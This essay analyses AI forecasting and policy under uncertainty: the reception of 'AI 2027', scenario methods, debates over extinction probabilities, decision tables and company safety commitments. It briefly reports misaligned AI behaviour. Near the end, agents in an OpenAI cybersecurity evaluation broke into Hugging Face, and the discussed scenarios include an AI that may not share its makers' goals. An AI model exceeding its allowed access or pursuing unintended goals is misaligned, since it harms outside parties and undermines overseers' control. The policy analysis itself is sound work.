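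The transport workshops are the closest comparison, because experts in the field spent hours on a detailed story about decisions that mattered. If their results apply, people who read one AI scenario will tend to shift their views towards it, especially if they had no firm opinion before. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics fit this pattern, since they started with strong views and hardly changed them. But Phadnis and his colleagues left open how long the effect lasts, so a frightened reader might return to their old estimate after a week.

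Testing this on AI scenarios would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read *AI 2027*, an equally detailed story of slow progress, or a page of probabilities, then ask everyone to estimate dates and risks a month later. Without such a test, the only evidence of how *AI 2027* affected its readers is what some of them wrote about it.

### A title that looked like a prediction

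Many of these readers thought the AI Futures Project expected AGI or disaster in 2027. Marcus's November 2025 reaction to the team's later dates was one example. Another critic, who had read the supporting research closely enough to object to it, called 2027 an insane median for AI doom. A co-author replied that his own median had never been that early. If careful critics made this mistake, casual readers probably did too, though nobody seems to have counted them.

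The team chose 2027 partly because Kokotajlo thought it was the most likely single year, and partly to avoid rewriting a nearly finished draft. They also wanted the scenario to present Kokotajlo's own view, because they thought one person with the final say would write a better story than a committee. His co-authors' median estimates were later, but they considered 2027 plausible enough to work on. One of them said afterwards that he could reasonably have argued for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's. He had given some weight to the idea that people needed to hear how soon things might become extreme, but said the team had not explicitly chosen the year to attract attention.

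He thought a writer could fairly set a scenario in any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of their forecast, as long as they were open about it. That rule would also have allowed a story set in the early 2030s, so it doesn't explain why the team chose an early date. Readers will also remember the date in the title better than a percentile in a footnote.

A defender of the title *AI 2027* compared it to planning a project. Someone may think a project will take six months, but get only four when they add up the time for each step. The other two months are for delays they expect but can't name. A scenario also consists of steps its writer can name, so it will usually finish earlier than the writer's median. The comparison explains how an honest writer can end up with an early date. It also means that readers should add time to any date in a scenario, and *AI 2027* did not specify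 how much.

The obvious danger was that people would stop listening if nothing dramatic had happened by 2028. One critic feared that AI safety would then have the same reputation as the people who expected the world to end in 2012. The co-author called this a very reasonable concern, and said the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story to a later year. Others replied that a responsible expert should warn people about an early disaster even if it is less than 50% likely. They are right, since people buy fire insurance against much smaller risks. But the warning works only if the audience understands that disaster could come by 2027, and a title with a single year doesn't convey that uncertainty.

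By November 2026 the team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the title may turn out to look accurate. That would not show that it fairly summarised what the team believed in April 2025.

### Did the appendices make a guess look like a finding?

titotal suspected that graphs and code had made the scenario seem better supported than it was. Another critic went further and objected to the whole style of the website. It linked to nearly 200 pages of research, with footnotes, several named contributors and serious-looking typography. In this critic's view, these features implied a precision that the disclaimers denied, so adding more disclaimers would not help, and most readers would never reach the ones in the research pages anyway. The critic thought the estimates were no more reliable than those in an ordinary blog post, and proposed describing *AI 2027* as a best guess that used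 mathematics to combine arbitrary intuitions.

The co-author accepted most of that description. He agreed that the timelines and takeoff forecasts involved a lot of guesswork and that their summaries should have said so more clearly. He objected to the word "arbitrary" because the team had spent more time on these questions than almost anyone else, had used surveys for some of its guesses, and had something of a track record. He said the team had hesitated to add stronger warnings because some readers would then have dismissed the work as useless. He guessed that many people had taken the forecast too seriously and many others not seriously enough.

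Both sides were partly arguing about whether the guesses were any good. Even a good guess can look like a measurement, so whether the website misled people is a separate question. On that question the critic has the better case, because the team later put a warning about intuitive judgement on the timelines page. But the critic's remedy, publishing only the story, would have given readers less reason to trust it and no way to find the errors that titotal found.

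### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of the weather has no effect on the weather, but a forecast about AI companies can change what those companies do. Suppose that a company has a 40% chance of losing a model to thieves if nobody warns it, and that every 10 points in a published forecast make it spend enough on security to lower the real chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 40% cuts the real chance to 20%, and the forecast turns out to be too high because it was useful. To be accurate, the forecaster has to allow for the company's reaction and find a number p that remains correct after publication:

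p = 40% − p/2, so p is about 27%

A forecast can also help to bring about what it describes. Suppose the chance of an all-out AI race between two countries is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast add 5 points to that chance, because each government fears falling behind. A forecast of 20% would then raise the real chance to 30%. Only a forecast of 40% would be accurate, and publishing it would double the chance of a race.

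An official could read *AI 2027* as a warning to slow down or as advice to get ahead of China before 2027. In the story, China steals a model and is close behind the leading company, which gives the Americans strong reasons to keep going. The scenario's two endings were supposed to show where racing leads, but a reader may forget how the race ends.

There is little direct evidence for either effect. The cable television study found that imagining a benefit can change what people buy, but a decision about national AI policy involves many people and much larger interests. The transport workshops changed what experts recommended, but the researchers did not track what the agencies then built. China's part in the scenario's race had apparently not come true by August 2026, though the scenario could still have influenced American policy.

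Evidence of precautions is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, but companies had many recent reasons for caution, and nobody can tell what he would have said without *AI 2027*. In August the team decided to assume that nobody slows AI down, which at least keeps a successful warning from counting as a failed forecast.

### Several scenarios instead of one

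If a single story sways readers towards the future it describes, an obvious remedy is to publish several. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, did this in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its team started with 25 factors that could affect policy and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. One was whether AI agents could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, had agreed to binding limits on AI development.

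Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. One rule ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI had sped up research, because governments would otherwise not see AI as urgent enough. This rule alone removes a quarter of the combinations, leaving 384. CFG reports that the British government used the same general method, called morphological analysis, for its AI scenarios for 2030.

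The method makes a team consider futures that nobody would have thought to write a story about, and it leaves a record of what the team removed, so readers can question the removals. For example, CFG removed another 48 combinations by deciding that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of all others while the leading American company was less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. But by CFG's definitions, both conditions would be true if a Chinese company had a one-year lead. The rule therefore discards a future that American and European governments would very much want to prepare for.

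CFG says its scenarios are not predictive, and one of its choices supports this. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because misuse was more relevant to policymakers and the set had to stay small, not because it thought such futures unlikely. That is sensible for a planning exercise, but a reader who finds misuse in every future with freely available models could easily conclude that misuse is certain.

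Readers may also treat the share of scenarios with a given outcome as its probability. If three of four scenarios have fast progress, fast progress may seem 75% likely. If the publisher adds another fast scenario because that future has more interesting variants, the share rises to 80%, although nothing in the world has changed. In the demand experiment, readers given two opposite scenarios still favoured the one that fitted the latest news. Several scenarios show readers more possibilities than one does, but not how much weight to give each.

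### Does each scenario need a probability?

Many scenario planners refuse to say how likely their scenarios are, but it's difficult to choose a set without having some idea. *Scenario planning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that some well-known guides recommend scenarios of roughly equal probability. This rule would allow a set of three with chances of 25%, 35% and 40%, but not one with chances of 1%, 10% and 89%. Planners who apply it to AI have to take a side in the main dispute, which is over how likely a catastrophe is. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would include an existential catastrophe in its set, but the sceptics would leave it out, even though it is the future the concerned group most wants governments to prepare for.

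Climate scientists disagreed in 2001 about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had published 40 scenarios of future emissions without giving any of them a probability. Its projections of warming by 2100 ranged from 1.4°C to 5.8°C. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not tell whether the top of that range was a serious danger or a remote possibility. He argued that if the experts declined to estimate the odds, people who knew less would.

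Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in natural science come from repeated observations, and nobody can observe the next century repeatedly. Emissions also depend on choices people have not yet made. They thought that giving a probability would have made this uncertainty look like knowledge. Some planners still want to do without probabilities. For example, *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) proposes a method to help risk assessors go beyond probabilities and expect surprises.

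The use of RCP8.5, the highest-emissions scenario in a later set of climate scenarios, supports Schneider. Its developers had meant it as the upper end of what could happen without climate policies, but many researchers described it as "business as usual", and news reports presented its results as the expected future. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario required the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming. Other researchers defended the scenario on the grounds that total emissions since 2005 had followed it closely. That was a reason to use it for the near future, but it gave little support to the scenario's assumptions about coal in 2100.

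A published probability might have prevented some of this, but probably not all of it. The AI Futures Project published its spread of dates for *AI 2027*, and many people still treated the year in the title as the forecast. The probability has to appear next to the scenario's name, where readers will see it.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choices is harder to answer, but it applies differently to different readers. An American president deciding whether to slow AI development gains nothing from being told there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, because the decision is the president's own. A forecast of each choice's consequences would help. A minister in Belgium can't make that decision and has to prepare for whatever the Americans do, so the minister needs estimates like this one.

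## Which decisions can rest on imprecise forecasts?

A minister preparing for other countries' choices about AI needs estimates, but the available ones may be too unreliable to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this is true of estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts, only to governments relying on them. They think a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that no forecaster can give good reasons for any particular number.

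### Why extinction forecasts are hard to justify

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, the reference classes people have suggested are extinctions of other animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps anyone estimate how likely developers are to build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

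A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a worldwide famine, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI companies and governments behave.

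That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. The form of the question can matter even more. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes the institute's survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%. The institute then asked people from the same sample to complete "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. These graduates had probably thought about the question for minutes, so this result is weaker evidence against the estimates of forecasters who have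 thought about it for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

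This overstates the problem. If both forecasters answered the same questions, the same reasoning would require only about 100,000 questions, and a simpler check needs far fewer. If someone correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. So it is possible to catch someone who habitually exaggerates rare dangers. But a good record on bank failures and earthquakes might not carry over to extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes still holds.

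A product manager at Metaculus replied that people forecast whether or not they use numbers. "Negligible" and "not urgent" are forecasts too, and different readers take such words to mean very different things. Numbers also make changes in a forecast visible. In mid-December 2021, an article in *Foreign Policy* argued that Russia probably wouldn't attack Ukraine, while Metaculus users gave an invasion by the end of 2022 a 34% chance. Their figure rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

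The example shows that numerical forecasts can be useful for an unusual event. But invasions have many precedents, and this question had an answer within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for similar reasons, so the dispute is mainly about forecasts of extinction.

A reader of their essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about an unprecedented future, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. They anticipate this objection and argue that people who want to limit freedom carry the burden of proof. This principle is reasonable for a democracy and gives a reason to prefer one policy when the odds are unknown, but it doesn't make that policy safer.

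Another reader pointed out that officials choosing a policy need to estimate how much it would change the probability of doom. From a forecast that puts the risk at 10%, an official can't tell whether a new law would cut it to 5%, leave it unchanged or raise it to 12%.

### A table of losses

A government that declines to forecast still has to choose a policy. In the example below, it has three options, and the losses are invented, on a scale where 100 is the worst. "Fast AI" means AI that outperforms top human experts within a few years.

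| Policy | Loss if AI is fast | Loss if AI is slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Monitor and prepare | 35 | 2 | 25 |
| Restrict heavily | 10 | 30 | 30 |

If p is the probability of fast AI, the expected losses are:

Wait: 100p

Monitor and prepare: 35p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 33p

Restrict heavily: 10p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 20p

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss if the probability of fast AI is between about 3% and 53%. Waiting is better only below that range, and heavy restriction only above it. Two people who put the probability at 5% and 50% should therefore both choose monitoring, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. An official who calls the probability unknowable and therefore waits is acting as if it were below about 3%. Placing the burden of proof on those who would limit freedom doesn't justify waiting, because hiring people to test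 AI models hardly limits anyone's freedom.

The regrets in the last column of the table don't depend on probabilities. A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss the government could have had in the same future. If AI is fast, restricting is best, and the regret is 90 for waiting and 25 for monitoring. If AI is slow, waiting is best, and the regret for restricting is 30. Monitoring therefore has the smallest worst-case regret, but its margin over restriction is only 5. If monitoring's loss with fast AI were 41 instead of 35, restriction would have the smallest worst-case regret. Monitoring would still have the lowest expected loss for any p from about 3% to 47%.

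If monitoring isn't available, the choice between waiting and restricting depends on whether p is above 25%. The person who puts p at 5% now favors waiting, while the person who puts it at 50% favors restricting. If the government waits because it believes the 5% estimate, but the 50% estimate is right, its expected loss is 50 instead of 20. A forecast has to be precise only when it is near the threshold, where choosing the wrong policy adds little to the expected loss. At 26%, for instance, waiting has an expected loss of 26 and restricting 24.8.

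The losses are also guesses, and changing them can affect the decision more than changing p. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restriction makes AI more dangerous, the loss from restriction with fast AI might be 60 instead of 10. Monitoring would then be better than restriction in both futures, and no forecast of fast AI could justify restriction. Much of the disagreement about restriction is therefore about its effects, which better timelines can't settle.

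Monitoring also works only if the warning comes in time. Indicators can fail when they are needed most, as METR's time horizon did. If failed warnings raised the loss from monitoring under fast AI to 90, monitoring would be the best policy only for p between about 17% and 26%.

Even in the original table, some forecasts don't settle the choice. In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That range includes 53%, the point at which restriction becomes better than monitoring. A government that trusted their forecast would learn more by studying the effects of restriction than by asking for a narrower range.

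### Testing a plan in hundreds of futures

Most real decisions require considering more than two possible futures. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the builders of RAND's combat simulations to predict the coming war. The builders declined, saying their models were for insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

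*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues at RAND, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method that uses such models to test plans. It is meant for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on how the world works or how likely different futures are. Analysts start from a plan and search for the futures in which it fails, instead of searching for the best plan in the most likely future.

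The decision-makers first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and search the results for the combinations of conditions that determine whether the plan succeeds or fails. Everyone then compares possible fixes to the plan and decides which are worth making. They repeat the process with the revised plan until they are satisfied.

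Lempert and his colleagues applied the method to the water plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing part of Southern California. The 2005 plan would have raised the region's groundwater use by 75% and its recycled water use by 600%, but it did not account for climate change. The analysts tested it in 200 futures that varied in climate, import prices and how successfully the plan was carried out. In about 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which the agency counted as failure.

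Costs were high only when rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could therefore look for changes that helped in those conditions. One was to keep its plan but check every five years whether demand was outgrowing supply, and act if the gap passed a set limit. This alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose to do this, expand recycling, and store more water from wet years, which left 25. Adopting every available improvement immediately would have removed nearly all of the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

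These scenario counts aren't probabilities, but the agency could see that regular checks were worth having without knowing the chance of failure. Lempert and his colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan. The researchers were describing their own method's success, but their claim is plausible because a customer who expected no climate change could see that the checks would cost little if nothing went wrong.

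The method can also be used to find a hidden assumption on which the answer depends. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurance against terrorism. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert's team varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. Both agencies had set that share at zero, but at almost any other value the guarantee would have saved taxpayers money.

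*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using robust decision making for AI, with adaptive policies and thousands of generated scenarios. The difficulty is supplying the model. Hydrologists know roughly how rainfall becomes groundwater, but nobody has a comparable account of how a reporting law changes what an AI company does. Running a poor model 10,000 times explores its assumptions thoroughly but may miss whatever it leaves out.

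Even without a computer, officials can ask the method's central question, which is what assumptions would make a policy fail if they were wrong. For example, a law that relies on companies to report dangerous abilities fails if companies don't look for them. The government could make that less likely by paying for outside tests, and could decide now what to do if a company refused them. GO-Science, the British government's science office, has published *AI Scenarios 2030* for such exercises. The report combines six major uncertainties into five stories and leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes.

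Choosing any set of scenarios still requires some idea of their probabilities. If AI progresses slowly until 2050 in every scenario chosen, for example, waiting looks robust. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes, but a real one is more likely to work only in some, so planners need to know roughly how likely those are.

### When the middle course is missing

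titotal ended his critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model by advising people to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that would go badly wrong if their forecast did. He had seen people base life decisions on the model, and he declined to offer a forecast of his own because he thought that it would only encourage overconfidence.

Lifland replied that he basically agreed. He thought long timelines were plausible, and that people mostly shouldn't do things that would turn out terribly if AI took longer. But he doubted that anyone could follow the advice without at least a vague idea of how likely different futures were. Another reader asked which better model people should base their decisions on. One answer was to use many models, including some in which progress stalls, and to give *AI 2027* little weight.

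A writer who works on AI governance raised the more basic objection that robust plans may not exist in that field, or may not be much good. Laws that could pass in the next two to five years differ greatly from those that could pass over several decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might join a state government or work with the current administration immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a decade becoming an expert. A person who tries to do half of each may do both badly.

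Whether the objection holds depends on how good the mixed plan is. Suppose the short-timeline plan is worth 10 points if AI comes soon and 1 if it comes late, and the long-timeline plan is worth 1 if AI comes soon and 10 if it comes late. If a mixed plan is worth 7 either way, it is the best choice whenever the chance of early AI is between one-third and two-thirds. If it is worth only 4, it is never the best choice, because even at 50%, where the forecast favours neither specialised plan, each of them averages 5.5.

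An organisation, unlike a single person, can give half its staff the short-timeline plan and half the long-timeline one, which in this example yields 5.5 points in both futures. The conflict is therefore worst for individuals choosing a career, and for things a country can't divide, such as a treaty or a president's attention. It is also worse when one plan undermines the other. For example, a false alarm now can make people less likely to believe later warnings.

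The same writer argued that most of the life decisions people had based on short timelines were reasonable hedges, such as saving less and having children later. But how risky these hedges are depends on the person. A 25-year-old who postpones having children for three years can usually still have them, but a 40-year-old may not be able to. titotal's advice is most useful for decisions that can't be undone, because a forecaster may change their mind after the reader has acted.

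### Policies that both camps accept

If a middle course exists for governments, it probably includes policies that people with opposite forecasts already support. Contributors to *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* endorsed several in a joint essay. The table shows how each could help in either future.

| Policy | If AI is fast | If AI is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies | Outsiders learn about dangerous abilities sooner | Regulators find ordinary faults and misuse |
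| Government capacity to follow and understand AI | Officials can check companies' claims before it's too late | Officials write better rules for everyday products |
| Keeping AI from making important decisions or controlling critical systems | An AI with unintended goals can do less damage | Unreliable AI causes fewer accidents |
| Watching for a secret, AI-driven acceleration of research | Governments have some warning | The search costs little and finds nothing |

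Both sides also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, which helps explain why heavy restriction isn't on the list. Another candidate is the strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which argues that the United States should take steps that prevent a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win a race to AGI or hold back progress. The strategy fits the middle course well, though neither camp appears to have endorsed it.

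People who agree on a policy can still disagree about how much of it is needed. Someone who expects slow change might be satisfied with annual audits, but an AI that improves greatly in four months could become dangerous between audits. The joint list also falls short of what one side wants. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the AI Futures Project was calling for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project doesn't think monitoring and preparing would be enough if AI advances quickly.

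### Writing out how a policy would succeed

The AI Futures Project tests such proposals with a method described in its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The policy's author must write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes things better, asking at each step what happens next and whether any company or government would gain by doing something different. If the author can't write such a scenario, the policy has a serious weakness, but writing one is only a minimum test.

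The team gives the example of a law making AI companies liable for harm. In the world of *AI 2027*, the leading company has an AI that speeds up its research by a factor of 50 and may not share its makers' goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must either continue with a dangerous AI or lose its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice. A supporter of the law could answer that it is meant for a different scenario, in which criminals misuse AI. The supporter and the critic would then know that they disagree about which danger is more likely, and could stop arguing about liability in general.

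The method also changed one of the team's proposals. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country had a superhuman coder. When they wrote the scene, they realised that neither government would trust an agreement it couldn't check, and that much of the technology for checking didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This finding holds whenever the agreement happens, because the technology has to come first.

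The date still affects when to start. If the technology takes three years to develop, a government that waits until superhuman coders are a year away will be two years late. But starting early gives up little compared with a pause, so a government doesn't need a confident forecast to begin.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies the method to a complete plan. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the rest of the plan depends on a joint regulatory system with China.

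The plan's detail let critics raise more exact objections than they could have raised against a general call for international cooperation. One reader argued that the plan would fail if researchers discovered and published a way to build a superhuman AI on modest computers, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers could share. One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if both governments learned of such a discovery by inspecting each other's laboratories, since each could then run the AI in secret. A third reader preferred to limit the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many futures.

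Some readers doubted the test itself. One objected that Donald Trump's decisions often don't follow anyone's interests, so a story in which governments act rationally could mislead. Someone replying for the AI Futures Project agreed that people don't always follow their incentives, but said that a plan requiring a major government to act against its interests should explain why it would. Another reader pointed out that scenario writers can assume, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to order a pause, when nobody may have it.

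The method's greatest weakness is that authors write the success stories for their own policies. Tversky and Kahneman warned that such stories tend to be too convincing, and the team acknowledges that authors may overestimate how likely their own scenarios are. An opponent could reduce this problem by writing an equally detailed story of how the same policy fails.

### Safeguards tied to what AI can do

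Another way to avoid relying on dates is an if-then commitment, in which a company promises that if one of its models shows a certain dangerous ability, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. People who expect that ability next year and people who expect it in 2050 can support the same promise, because it requires almost nothing of the company until the ability appears. The promise also meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public reasons, since a test result is easier to explain to voters than a forecast of extinction.

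The company has to set the trigger early enough to leave time to respond, so it must forecast how fast AI will improve. Suppose a safeguard takes eight months to build and the ability doubles every four months. The ability will double twice during the work, so the company must start when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every two months, the company must start at a sixteenth. A commitment that needs no date can therefore still fail if the company misjudges how fast AI will improve.

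In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its early safety policy, in which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that if one company stops while an equally capable rival continues, the danger remains and the more cautious company loses influence. But the new condition lets Anthropic keep going in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. The AI Futures Project had judged that the lead among American companies in 2025 was at most about two months, so the promise to pause might rarely apply.

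OpenAI's commitment held up better. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models with a "High" level of dangerous ability, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

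Nobody had to predict in 2025 when a model would reach that level. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule the danger out. But it had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February, so it had less than seven months between the two levels. Work on any safeguard that took longer to build would have had to start before that first warning.

The commitment also didn't prevent harm during testing. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, about seven weeks before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A commitment triggered by test results also needs rules for how the tests are run.

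Two cases are too few to show when companies keep such promises, but OpenAI had much less to lose than Anthropic. OpenAI could restrict some of Astra's abilities and still sell the model, whereas Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading companies if it had paused. Each company also wrote its own rules, judged its own models and could change the policy when it became inconvenient. A law that applied the same triggers to every company would remove much of the competitive reason for abandoning them, at least within one country. Legislators would still have to decide who runs the tests and what happens when the result is unclear.
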